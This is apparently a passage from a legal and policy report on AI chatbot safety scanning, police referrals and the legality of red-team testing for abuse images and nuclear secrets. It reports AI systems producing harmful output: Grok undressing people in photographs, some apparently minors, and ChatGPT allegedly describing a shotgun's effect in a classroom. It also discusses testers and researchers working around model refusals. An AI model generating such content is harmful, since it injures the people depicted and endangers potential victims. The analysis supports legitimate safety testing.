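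Vendors have had more success arguing that they did not read messages "in transit". A California court ruled for a retailer after its expert showed that the chat vendor could not have intercepted messages in transit, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026). The federal appeals court for California had reached a similar result in *Gutierrez v. Converse* in 2025, though that decision does not bind other courts. In September 2026 Google defeated a section 631 claim over web tracking for the same reason, as MLex's *US judge rules in favor of Google on CIPA claims* (2026) reports. These rulings suggest a design in which the vendor stores each message before scanning it. But a chatbot has to process a message at once to answer it, and in *Ambriz* the court found it enough to allege that Google learned what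 callers said before its business customer did, or at the same moment.

*The Collapse of Capability Theory* predicts that the capability test will fail for another reason. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the appeals court held that tracking someone's routine browsing, without collecting anything embarrassing or invasive, caused no injury that would let them sue in federal court. By that reasoning, the mere ability to misuse data is no injury either. The prediction has not come true so far. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee found that people whose meetings Otter.ai had recorded and transcribed plausibly alleged an injury, and she let their federal and California wiretap claims proceed (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). She dismissed their claim of unauthorised computer access (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over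 Privacy Concerns*, 2026). The federal rule on injury does not apply in California's own courts, so a plaintiff who fails on that ground can try again there.

None of these cases involved scanning for danger. If the shop asks the vendor to watch for threats against its staff, the vendor looks like a tool the shop is using, much like a tape recorder. If the vendor also uses flagged chats to improve the classifier it sells to everybody, it is using the data for itself and could count as an eavesdropper even under the extension test, which is the more lenient one. To stay protected under that test, a vendor may have to give up using the chats its scanner flags to improve its product.

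In California, it is unclear whether a vendor may legally scan a customer's chat without the customer's consent. Scanning is lawful with consent, which a shop can obtain by telling customers, before they type anything, that an outside company will process and review the chat. Farley and Saladrigas warn that the usual notice that a call may be recorded might not be enough, because it mentions neither the vendor nor the analysis.

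### Is a chatbot a communications service in Europe?

The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting their communications without their consent, subject to narrow exceptions. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies. Under the law, these are "interpersonal" services, meaning that they enable an exchange between a finite number of persons, in which the participants choose the recipients.

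A person alone with a chatbot is not communicating with another human, so the Directive's ban on interception probably does not apply. The provider is a legal person and so arguably the other party, but the user is not trying to reach the company's staff. No EU court has decided the point. The answer changes when the model joins a conversation between people, as in the group chats OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025, because such a service looks much more like a messaging app. Scanning a group chat for signs of a planned attack would then require the consent of everyone in it, unless a national law allowed the scanning.

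The GDPR still applies where the Directive does not. Its most useful ground for scanning is legitimate interests, which requires that the provider have a genuine purpose, that the scanning be necessary for it, and that users' rights not outweigh it. Preventing a poisoning easily meets the first condition. Meeting the second depends on the system's design, since a provider cannot justify having staff read whole conversations if anonymous summaries would be enough. A system in which software scans everything and people read only what it flags has a reasonable chance of passing.

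Scanning for suicide risk is harder to justify, because a statement that someone wants to die is probably health data under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not enough for that. The exception for saving a life applies only when the person is incapable of consenting, so the provider needs explicit consent or a specific national law. The user's consent does not cover what he types about his mother's depression. British law has a more suitable provision, which allows the use of such data to protect children and adults at risk when asking for consent is not practical. Flags for suspected crimes raise a similar problem across the EU, because Article 10 restricts private companies' handling of data about offences.

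In the EU, then, scanning a one-to-one conversation is lawful in some forms.

### The temporary exception for child abuse material

The EU has made one exception for services that the ePrivacy Directive does cover. A 2021 regulation let messaging services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material and for adults soliciting children. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and it lapsed after 3 April. PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would continue scanning anyway. They did so openly for more than three months without the rule that had made it lawful.

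In late July the EU adopted a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the planned permanent law too. They still disagree about whether providers may voluntarily scan for new material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve it. They are due to meet next on 8 December.

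The temporary exception is narrow. The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted communications, and requires a person to confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it. The exception lifts only the ePrivacy ban, so the company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. It does not cover scanning for content about suicide, violence or weapons.

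One condition fits AI particularly badly. Software that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance" of a message and able only to detect patterns that point to possible abuse. This describes a program that looks for known phrases fairly well, but a language model makes fewer mistakes precisely because it works out what a message means. A provider that used one in a group chat would struggle to show that it met the condition.

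Oddly, a provider can probably scan a person's most private conversation with a chatbot on the general grounds in the GDPR, while a much less intimate message to a friend has stronger protection.

### Laws that require providers to notice suicidal users

Some American states now penalise companies that have no way of detecting users in crisis. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. According to Jones Walker, California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires crisis protocols. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 operators must report how many crisis referrals they made. At least 78 chatbot bills appeared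 in 27 states in the first weeks of 2026.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

Privacy law and a provider's own privacy promises can restrict scanning. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before collecting or inferring information about someone's mental health, unless it needs the information to provide what the person asked for. A provider that has promised not to keep or review conversations may commit deception if it secretly does either.

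A provider can usually satisfy both duties. It can check a message while the model is preparing its answer, show a crisis line number, add one to a counter and delete the message. California's report must not contain personal information, so the counter is enough. Neither state's law requires the operator to store the conversation or show it to staff.

The compromise of checking each message and then deleting it can miss danger that becomes apparent only over weeks. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege in their suit against OpenAI that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Any one of those messages might not have been decisive, and a provider that deletes each message after checking it cannot tell how many there were. A provider that keeps the record can, but a court may later ask why it did nothing. The law therefore encourages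 basic detection but gives providers reason to be wary of anything more thorough. Separate rules govern whom to alert.

Shops' chatbots mostly escape this conflict, since California's law excludes bots used only for customer service.

### When a court overrides a promise to delete

The law can require a provider to keep conversations it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete. That included chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected unsuccessfully that the order forced it to break its commitments to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the case.

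The order did not reach business customers whose agreements provided that OpenAI would store nothing. There was no data to preserve.

The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with future data from accounts the publishers had identified. The parties then disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Wang ordered it to do so, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

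The order was about evidence, but it also changes the case for safety scanning. Any conversations that a provider keeps for its safety team are also available to people suing the provider, and sometimes to people suing its users. This favours scanning that keeps only limited data, such as scores and counts.

### Should conversations with a model be privileged?

In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order by proposing an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a rule that keeps a conversation out of court even when it is relevant. The Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It reasoned that patients will not speak frankly if a court might later hear what they said, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing the privilege.

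The argument applies reasonably well to chatbots. People tell them about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and many of these people cannot afford a therapist. It is also an argument against scanning that safety teams should take seriously, because a suicidal person who expects a stranger to read the conversation may say nothing. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for chatbots, but it is plausible, since Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the public learned about mass surveillance by the US government.

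Critics reply that lawyers and therapists have training, licences and duties to the client that a company selling subscriptions lacks. Altman's company, OpenAI, would also benefit directly, since a broad privilege could keep chat logs from people suing it, including the Raines. That is a serious objection to a privilege that belongs to the company. But a privilege that belonged to the user, as a patient's does, would let a bereaved family use the logs and would stop an opponent in a divorce from demanding them.

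American courts have not created such a privilege. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to others, including the government. A provider that notifies users of scanning to help make it lawful therefore also gives courts a reason to find that the conversations were never confidential.

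Legislators could separate the two questions. Lawyers have sent privileged messages for years through email services that scan for spam and viruses, and their clients do not lose the privilege because of this alone. A statute could treat automated safety checks on a chatbot the same way and set stricter conditions for review by people. It would also need an exception for imminent danger. Eleven of the twelve flags were mistaken, which is a reason to base that exception on what a reviewer has confirmed rather than on a classifier's score.

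## Whom may a provider tell about a dangerous conversation?

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police.

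O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that staff could see no "credible and imminent planning" at the time. The company told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Logic cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the messages described scenarios involving gun violence. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

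The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Once the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. In September, The Canadian Press (2026) reported on an article alleging that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The reviewers' decision is much harder to defend if they saw that exchange in June 2025 than if it took place on the second account.

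O'Leary says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before her letter, to cover users who never mention a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but published no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

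A referral does not guarantee a fast response. In March 2026 a Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* story. Police then arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

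Canadian law did not forbid OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter. PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute for businesses, lets a company go to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime somebody is about to commit. It also allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens a person's life, though the company must then promptly tell the user in writing, which is a problem when the user is the threat. A company that had honestly concluded that nobody was planning anything would have struggled to use either provision. But some employees thought the danger was real, and no privacy rule prevented a report on that basis. No law required one either, so the decision depended on OpenAI's own threshold for reporting.

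### The American bar on disclosure

OpenAI is an American company, so it also has to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2702, companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of stored messages to anyone, unless an exception applies. If a company wrongly discloses a user's messages, the user can sue for at least $1,000.

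Take again the man who asks a chatbot about poisons and mentions that his landlord lives alone. Three exceptions might let the provider tell somebody:

- Emergency. The provider may tell a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- Consent. The man can agree to disclosure, and terms of service that announce police referrals might count as his agreement if he had proper notice of them.
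- Accidental discovery. The provider may give police any contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A provider that scans for threats finds them on purpose, so it probably cannot use this one.

The emergency exception is broader than the threshold OpenAI applied in 2025, which required an "imminent" risk. The exception once required a reasonable belief in "immediate danger", but in 2002 Congress dropped the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. A provider must still believe that disclosure cannot wait, but the law did not require OpenAI to set its threshold at imminent risk.

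The exception narrowly limits whom the provider may tell. The provider can call the police but cannot warn the landlord. However, a separate rule lets the provider give account details to anyone outside government, so it could send the landlord the man's name and email address but not what he wrote.

Disclosure to foreign police is also a problem, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which on its face excludes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI could have sent the contents of the shooter's conversations to the FBI, which could have passed them on. To send them directly to Canadian police, as O'Leary's letter seems to envisage, it would have needed another legal ground, such as the user's consent.

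Congress requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a matching exception in section 2702 permits the disclosure. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. The reporting statute expressly does not require providers to search for the material.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

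Congress wrote the Act for email and for firms that stored or processed other people's data. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act also covers chatbots. She points out that courts have for more than twenty years treated data sent between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. She also found that a federal agent had cited the Act in a warrant application for a user's data from OpenAI, but she concedes that he may have copied a template. Panellists at an event described by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots are probably covered. No court has settled the question.

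But there are good arguments that the Act does not cover these conversations. It protects data held by a remote computing service only if the service is not authorized to access the contents for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A provider whose terms allow it to train models on conversations might not meet that condition. And a company does not become a provider of communication services merely because customers write to it.

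The best defence of scanning makes this doubt worse. A provider can argue that it is a party to the conversation under the Wiretap Act, because the user is writing to it. The Stored Communications Act, however, lets an intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If the provider is the recipient, it can give that consent itself, and the bar on disclosure hardly restricts it.

If the Act does not apply, the provider could warn the landlord or write directly to the RCMP, subject to state law and its own privacy promises. The duty to report child abuse material would probably not apply either, because it depends on the same definitions. Since it is unclear whether the Act applies, it is also unclear whether the provider may lawfully tell anyone other than American police. On either reading, the Act does not prohibit telling American police in a real emergency.

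### Disclosure under European law

The GDPR requires the provider to have a legal basis for the disclosure and to share no more than the purpose requires, but it does not list permitted recipients. Three bases could apply to the man with the poisons: disclosure may be necessary to protect somebody's life, it may serve a legitimate interest (the GDPR's preamble says that reporting possible crimes to the authorities is one), or another law may require it. The first basis could justify warning the landlord, which American law may forbid.

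Some European laws require a report. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the police when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that stores its users' conversations is a hosting service. German criminal law punishes anyone who receives credible information about a planned murder in time to prevent it and tells neither the authorities nor the intended victim. Britain has no such general duty, but since February 2026 its data protection law has recognised preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people as legitimate interests that need not be weighed against the user's interests.

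### What happens if the state orders the search

A government that wants more referrals could order providers to scan for threats. In the United States, this might make the results inadmissible in court. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not private companies, so it does not apply when a provider reads a message for its own reasons and hands it over. But a company acting as the government's agent is bound by the same rules as the police. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

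Suppose Congress required every provider to scan for planned violence and report it to the FBI, and prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder. His lawyer would argue that the provider searched his messages because a statute required it to, and that nobody had a warrant. If the judge agreed, the court could exclude the conversation and the poison that police found because of it.

Prosecutors could reply that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he told a company's chatbot, though the panellists at the Perkins Coie event thought this could depend on how a service collects, stores and shares conversations. Prosecutors could also argue that the police relied in good faith on a statute that no court had yet struck down, which the Supreme Court accepted as a reason to admit evidence in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987). That argument would not work if the police relied on the statute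 after a court had struck it down.

This is why the child abuse statute requires reporting but not searching. Courts have generally admitted evidence from providers' scans because the providers chose to scan. A duty to report known threats of violence could follow the same design, though it would reward companies that avoid learning of threats. The constitutional problem also mainly affects trials, because the police can still use a report to protect the landlord even if a judge later excludes the evidence.

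### The arithmetic of rare violence

A duty to report also has to be workable when few users are dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 people who are not.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
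|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 100,000 |

Only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If police spent two hours on each flagged user, they would need 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work from 100 officers. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one user in a million, rather than the current one in a thousand.

Human review helps. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the real ones, they will report about 1,000 harmless people and 89 dangerous ones to the police. But they must first read 100,000 people's conversations, and they will wrongly dismiss ten of the dangerous people the software flagged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

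A duty to report every flag would therefore be unworkable. A duty could apply once a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is serious, but it would still depend on a judgement like the one OpenAI's staff made in June 2025. If the law penalised only failures to report, companies would be pushed to report doubtful cases too. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter come to fewer than one for every four million weekly users, so the company is not forwarding raw flags. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the referrals were justified.

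### Therapists and the duty to warn

The obvious precedent for a duty to report is the duty American law places on therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states now require therapists to act, while others only permit it.

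The comparison with therapists supports some kind of duty, since OpenAI's reviewers also read what a dangerous person had said in confidence. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer usually has only a stranger's transcript, which may be fiction. The therapist's duty also normally requires an identifiable victim, and a teenager who writes about shooting people in general has not named one. Even if a provider knew the victim's name, the Stored Communications Act might bar it from warning her.

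There is also some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws were associated with about 5% more homicides. He attributed this to patients saying less or therapists avoiding dangerous patients. The comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but a chatbot user who fears a police visit can stop talking even more easily than a patient can.

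Courts may create a duty to warn for AI companies before legislators do. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it failed to warn police about the shooter. The province would have to persuade a court that a company owes the public a duty because of what one of its users typed. *Tarasoff* relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a ChatGPT subscription probably does not create such a relationship.

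### The new bills and their critics

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reporting. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told The Logic that the government would have to define any such threshold very narrowly. Geist (2026), who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, proposed starting with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

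The federal government's Bill C-34, from June 2026, is closer to Geist's proposal. As published by the Parliament of Canada, it would require chatbot operators to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to report how many notifications they made and to whom. The bill itself would not oblige them to notify anyone, although section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

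Public criteria for referring conversations to police would fill a gap. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic made two such referrals within six weeks and had published no threshold for either.

Civil liberties groups object that even this bill will encourage surveillance. An Epoch Times opinion piece argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies overcautious. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal charity that republished the piece, warns that responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate Canadians' protection against unreasonable search, and points to a separate bill, C-22, that would make it easier for police to learn who is behind an account. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the digital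 safety bill engages. The objection is weaker against C-34 than against a reporting mandate, since Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* finds no general duty to search for harmful content.

Mental health organisations worry instead about what happens when police arrive. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, has long argued that a person in a mental health crisis needs a mental health response, not a police one. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline, will not call emergency services without the caller's consent. Both positions predate the chatbot bills, but the case for them is stronger when a system usually flags the wrong people.

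C-34 partly addresses this concern. It would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a state bill, the PAUSE Act, that would likewise require companion chatbots to respond to credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others. A mistaken interruption causes little harm, and the user decides whom to tell, but an interruption would do little to stop someone who has already decided to attack.

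## Is it lawful to test whether a model will produce illegal material?

Scanning and police referrals begin once people are using a model. A developer would prefer to find out before release whether the model will generate an image of child abuse or explain how to build a nuclear weapon, and the most direct test is to try to make it do so. But a successful attempt may be a crime, because some laws prohibit creating or holding the material for any reason.

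### Child abuse images in American law

Two federal statutes matter most. Section 2252A of the criminal code prohibits possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child and images altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A prohibits producing or possessing obscene pictures of child abuse, even if the child does not exist. Producing such a picture carries five to twenty years in prison.

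Neither statute has a general exception for research, and a good motive is no defence. Larry Matthews, a radio journalist, said he had traded abuse images online to research a story, but in 2000 a federal appeals court held that this purpose would not excuse him.

Both statutes contain a narrow affirmative defence for somebody who had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody but the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. Congress wrote it for people who come across such images by accident. It covers possession but not production, and its limit of two images makes it nearly useless for testing. If a model produces an illegal image once in every 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the model produces them much more often, the tester soon has a third image and loses the defence.

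Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) explains that the Constitution limits prosecutions over such imagery. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without any real child, so an image that is not obscene and depicts no real person may be lawful. This is little help to a tester, who cannot know in advance what the model will generate, and a generated face might closely resemble that of a real child whose photograph was in the training data.

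A tester could also argue that they did not act "knowingly", because they hoped the model would refuse. This argument might work for the first image, but it is much less convincing if the tester continues after seeing it.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in a January 2026 *New York Times* article that the law does not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any developer over such a test, and a jury might well sympathise with one that was charged. But the employee who ran the test would face prison and registration as a sex offender, and most states have their own statutes and prosecutors, so a company lawyer has little reason to approve it. If the company hired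 a contractor or asked a rival to run the test, the contractor or rival would commit the offence instead.

A developer that never tests may also be at legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that providing a model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users generate, and that targeted precautions can reduce this risk. Direct testing would be one of the most informative precautions.

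### What developers do instead

Most companies rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Broadly, a developer can remove known abuse images from its training data, check that its filters block requests before the model responds, and draw inferences from how the model handles lawful material.

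Even with these methods, a developer can only guess how likely the model is to generate an illegal image once a request gets past the filters. It can lawfully measure how often requests get past them, but the number of illegal images depends on both rates. Suppose people make a million attempts and the filters miss one in a thousand. If the model generates an illegal image for 1% of the requests that get through, the result is ten images. At 90%, it is 900. The developer also cannot confirm that a change to the model has worked, because that would require a test it isn't allowed to run.

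Legal limits on testing do not explain every failure, though. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok found that it would edit photographs to undress people. At a user's request, Grok generated an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reproduces the apology. Many of the people in the edited pictures were adults, and xAI could have found the weakness by testing Grok on photographs of consenting adults, which American law does not prohibit.

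### Britain's authorised testers

British law was slightly more permissive to begin with. A person may possess an abuse image for a legitimate reason, and may make one if it is necessary to prevent or investigate crime. But it was doubtful whether these exceptions covered a company testing its own product. In the Lords, the Home Office minister David Hanson acknowledged that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

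On 12 November 2025 the government announced a scheme for authorised testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigate whether somebody built it for that purpose. The defence can cover making and possessing abuse images, as well as extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guidance on abusing children. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigating tools for generating abuse images. According to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), ministers widened it to include other risks, such as a model producing advice on grooming.

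The UK government expects to authorise a small number of organisations as testers. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Government staff could also be authorised, according to its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

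Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office are to design the conditions with outside experts. The conditions will have to prevent images from leaking, limit what testers may do, and protect their wellbeing.

According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only parts of it took effect on 29 June. One of those parts was the power to create the testing defence. Nobody has the defence itself until the minister makes regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the minister authorises a particular tester. Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet, so a British developer that ran the test in December 2026 would have no more protection than it had before the announcement.

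The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The wording of the offence supports this, since it covers only tools that somebody made or adapted for that use. But a researcher who obtained a criminal's model to study it would possess such a tool, and might need the testing defence.

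The scheme would allow testing but not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The minister made no commitment when an MP asked about this in early 2026, replying that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI also cautions that testing before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download and run on their own computers.

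The United States has no equivalent. Stanford researchers recommended that Congress create a safe harbour for this kind of testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on the idea after the Grok episode, but Congress has not enacted it. Newser reports that she compared the delay to the government's slowness in protecting computer security researchers. The Justice Department waited until 2022, after major Russian hacks, to tell its prosecutors not to charge those researchers. A similar policy for abuse-image testing would be quicker than a statute, but it would not bind state prosecutors or a later administration.

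Canada has the broadest exception of the three countries. Its Criminal Code excuses conduct that has a legitimate purpose related to science, medicine, education, art or the administration of justice and poses no undue risk of harm to children. A careful developer would have a reasonable argument that this exception covers its testing, but could not be sure that a court would agree.

### Nuclear weapons information

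The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because the Act applies whether it came from a government laboratory or a private person's calculations. On that reading, a model that worked out an undisclosed feature of a warhead would have generated secret information on a company's servers.

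Courts have barely tested the "born secret" doctrine against private citizens. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb, based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

A well-meaning tester faces less legal risk here than with abuse images, because motive matters. The Act's main offences for private individuals apply to communicating secret data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe the data will be used that way. An employee who reports a dangerous answer to the company's safety team intends neither. Publishing the answer as evidence that the model is unsafe would be much riskier.

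The more practical difficulty is that uncleared employees cannot tell whether an answer is right, because the information needed to check it is classified. A model may produce a confident description of a weapon that would never work. If the company assumes that every technical answer is dangerous, it will block students and reactor engineers, but it may miss a correct answer by treating them all as nonsense.

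Anthropic dealt with both difficulties by letting people with clearance do the testing. From 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, assessed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure government environment. They could compare the answers with what they knew. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a level of classification that its staff were allowed to see. Without learning the underlying secrets, Anthropic's engineers used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The company said in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests.

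Testing for nuclear information is therefore lawful in some forms, but it is unclear how far the law lets a developer go on its own. The arrangement depends on the government's cooperation, which a small developer may not be able to get. It also requires the company and the public to trust conclusions they cannot check.

### Researchers outside the company

Independent researchers have legal problems even when the material they are looking for is legal. Suppose an academic wants to know whether a chatbot ranks CVs lower when the applicant's name sounds Black. She opens several accounts, sends thousands of automated requests and words some of them to get around the model's refusals. Three sets of rules might apply.

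The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his reason was improper. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake accounts would not commit a federal crime merely by breaching the sites' terms. An academic who breaches a company's terms to test its model for biased rankings is therefore probably safe at first. If the company bans her and she returns under another name, it could more plausibly argue that she has no authorisation at all. The Justice Department promised in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith research into security flaws, but a biased ranking probably isn't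 a security flaw, and the promise does not stop the company from suing.

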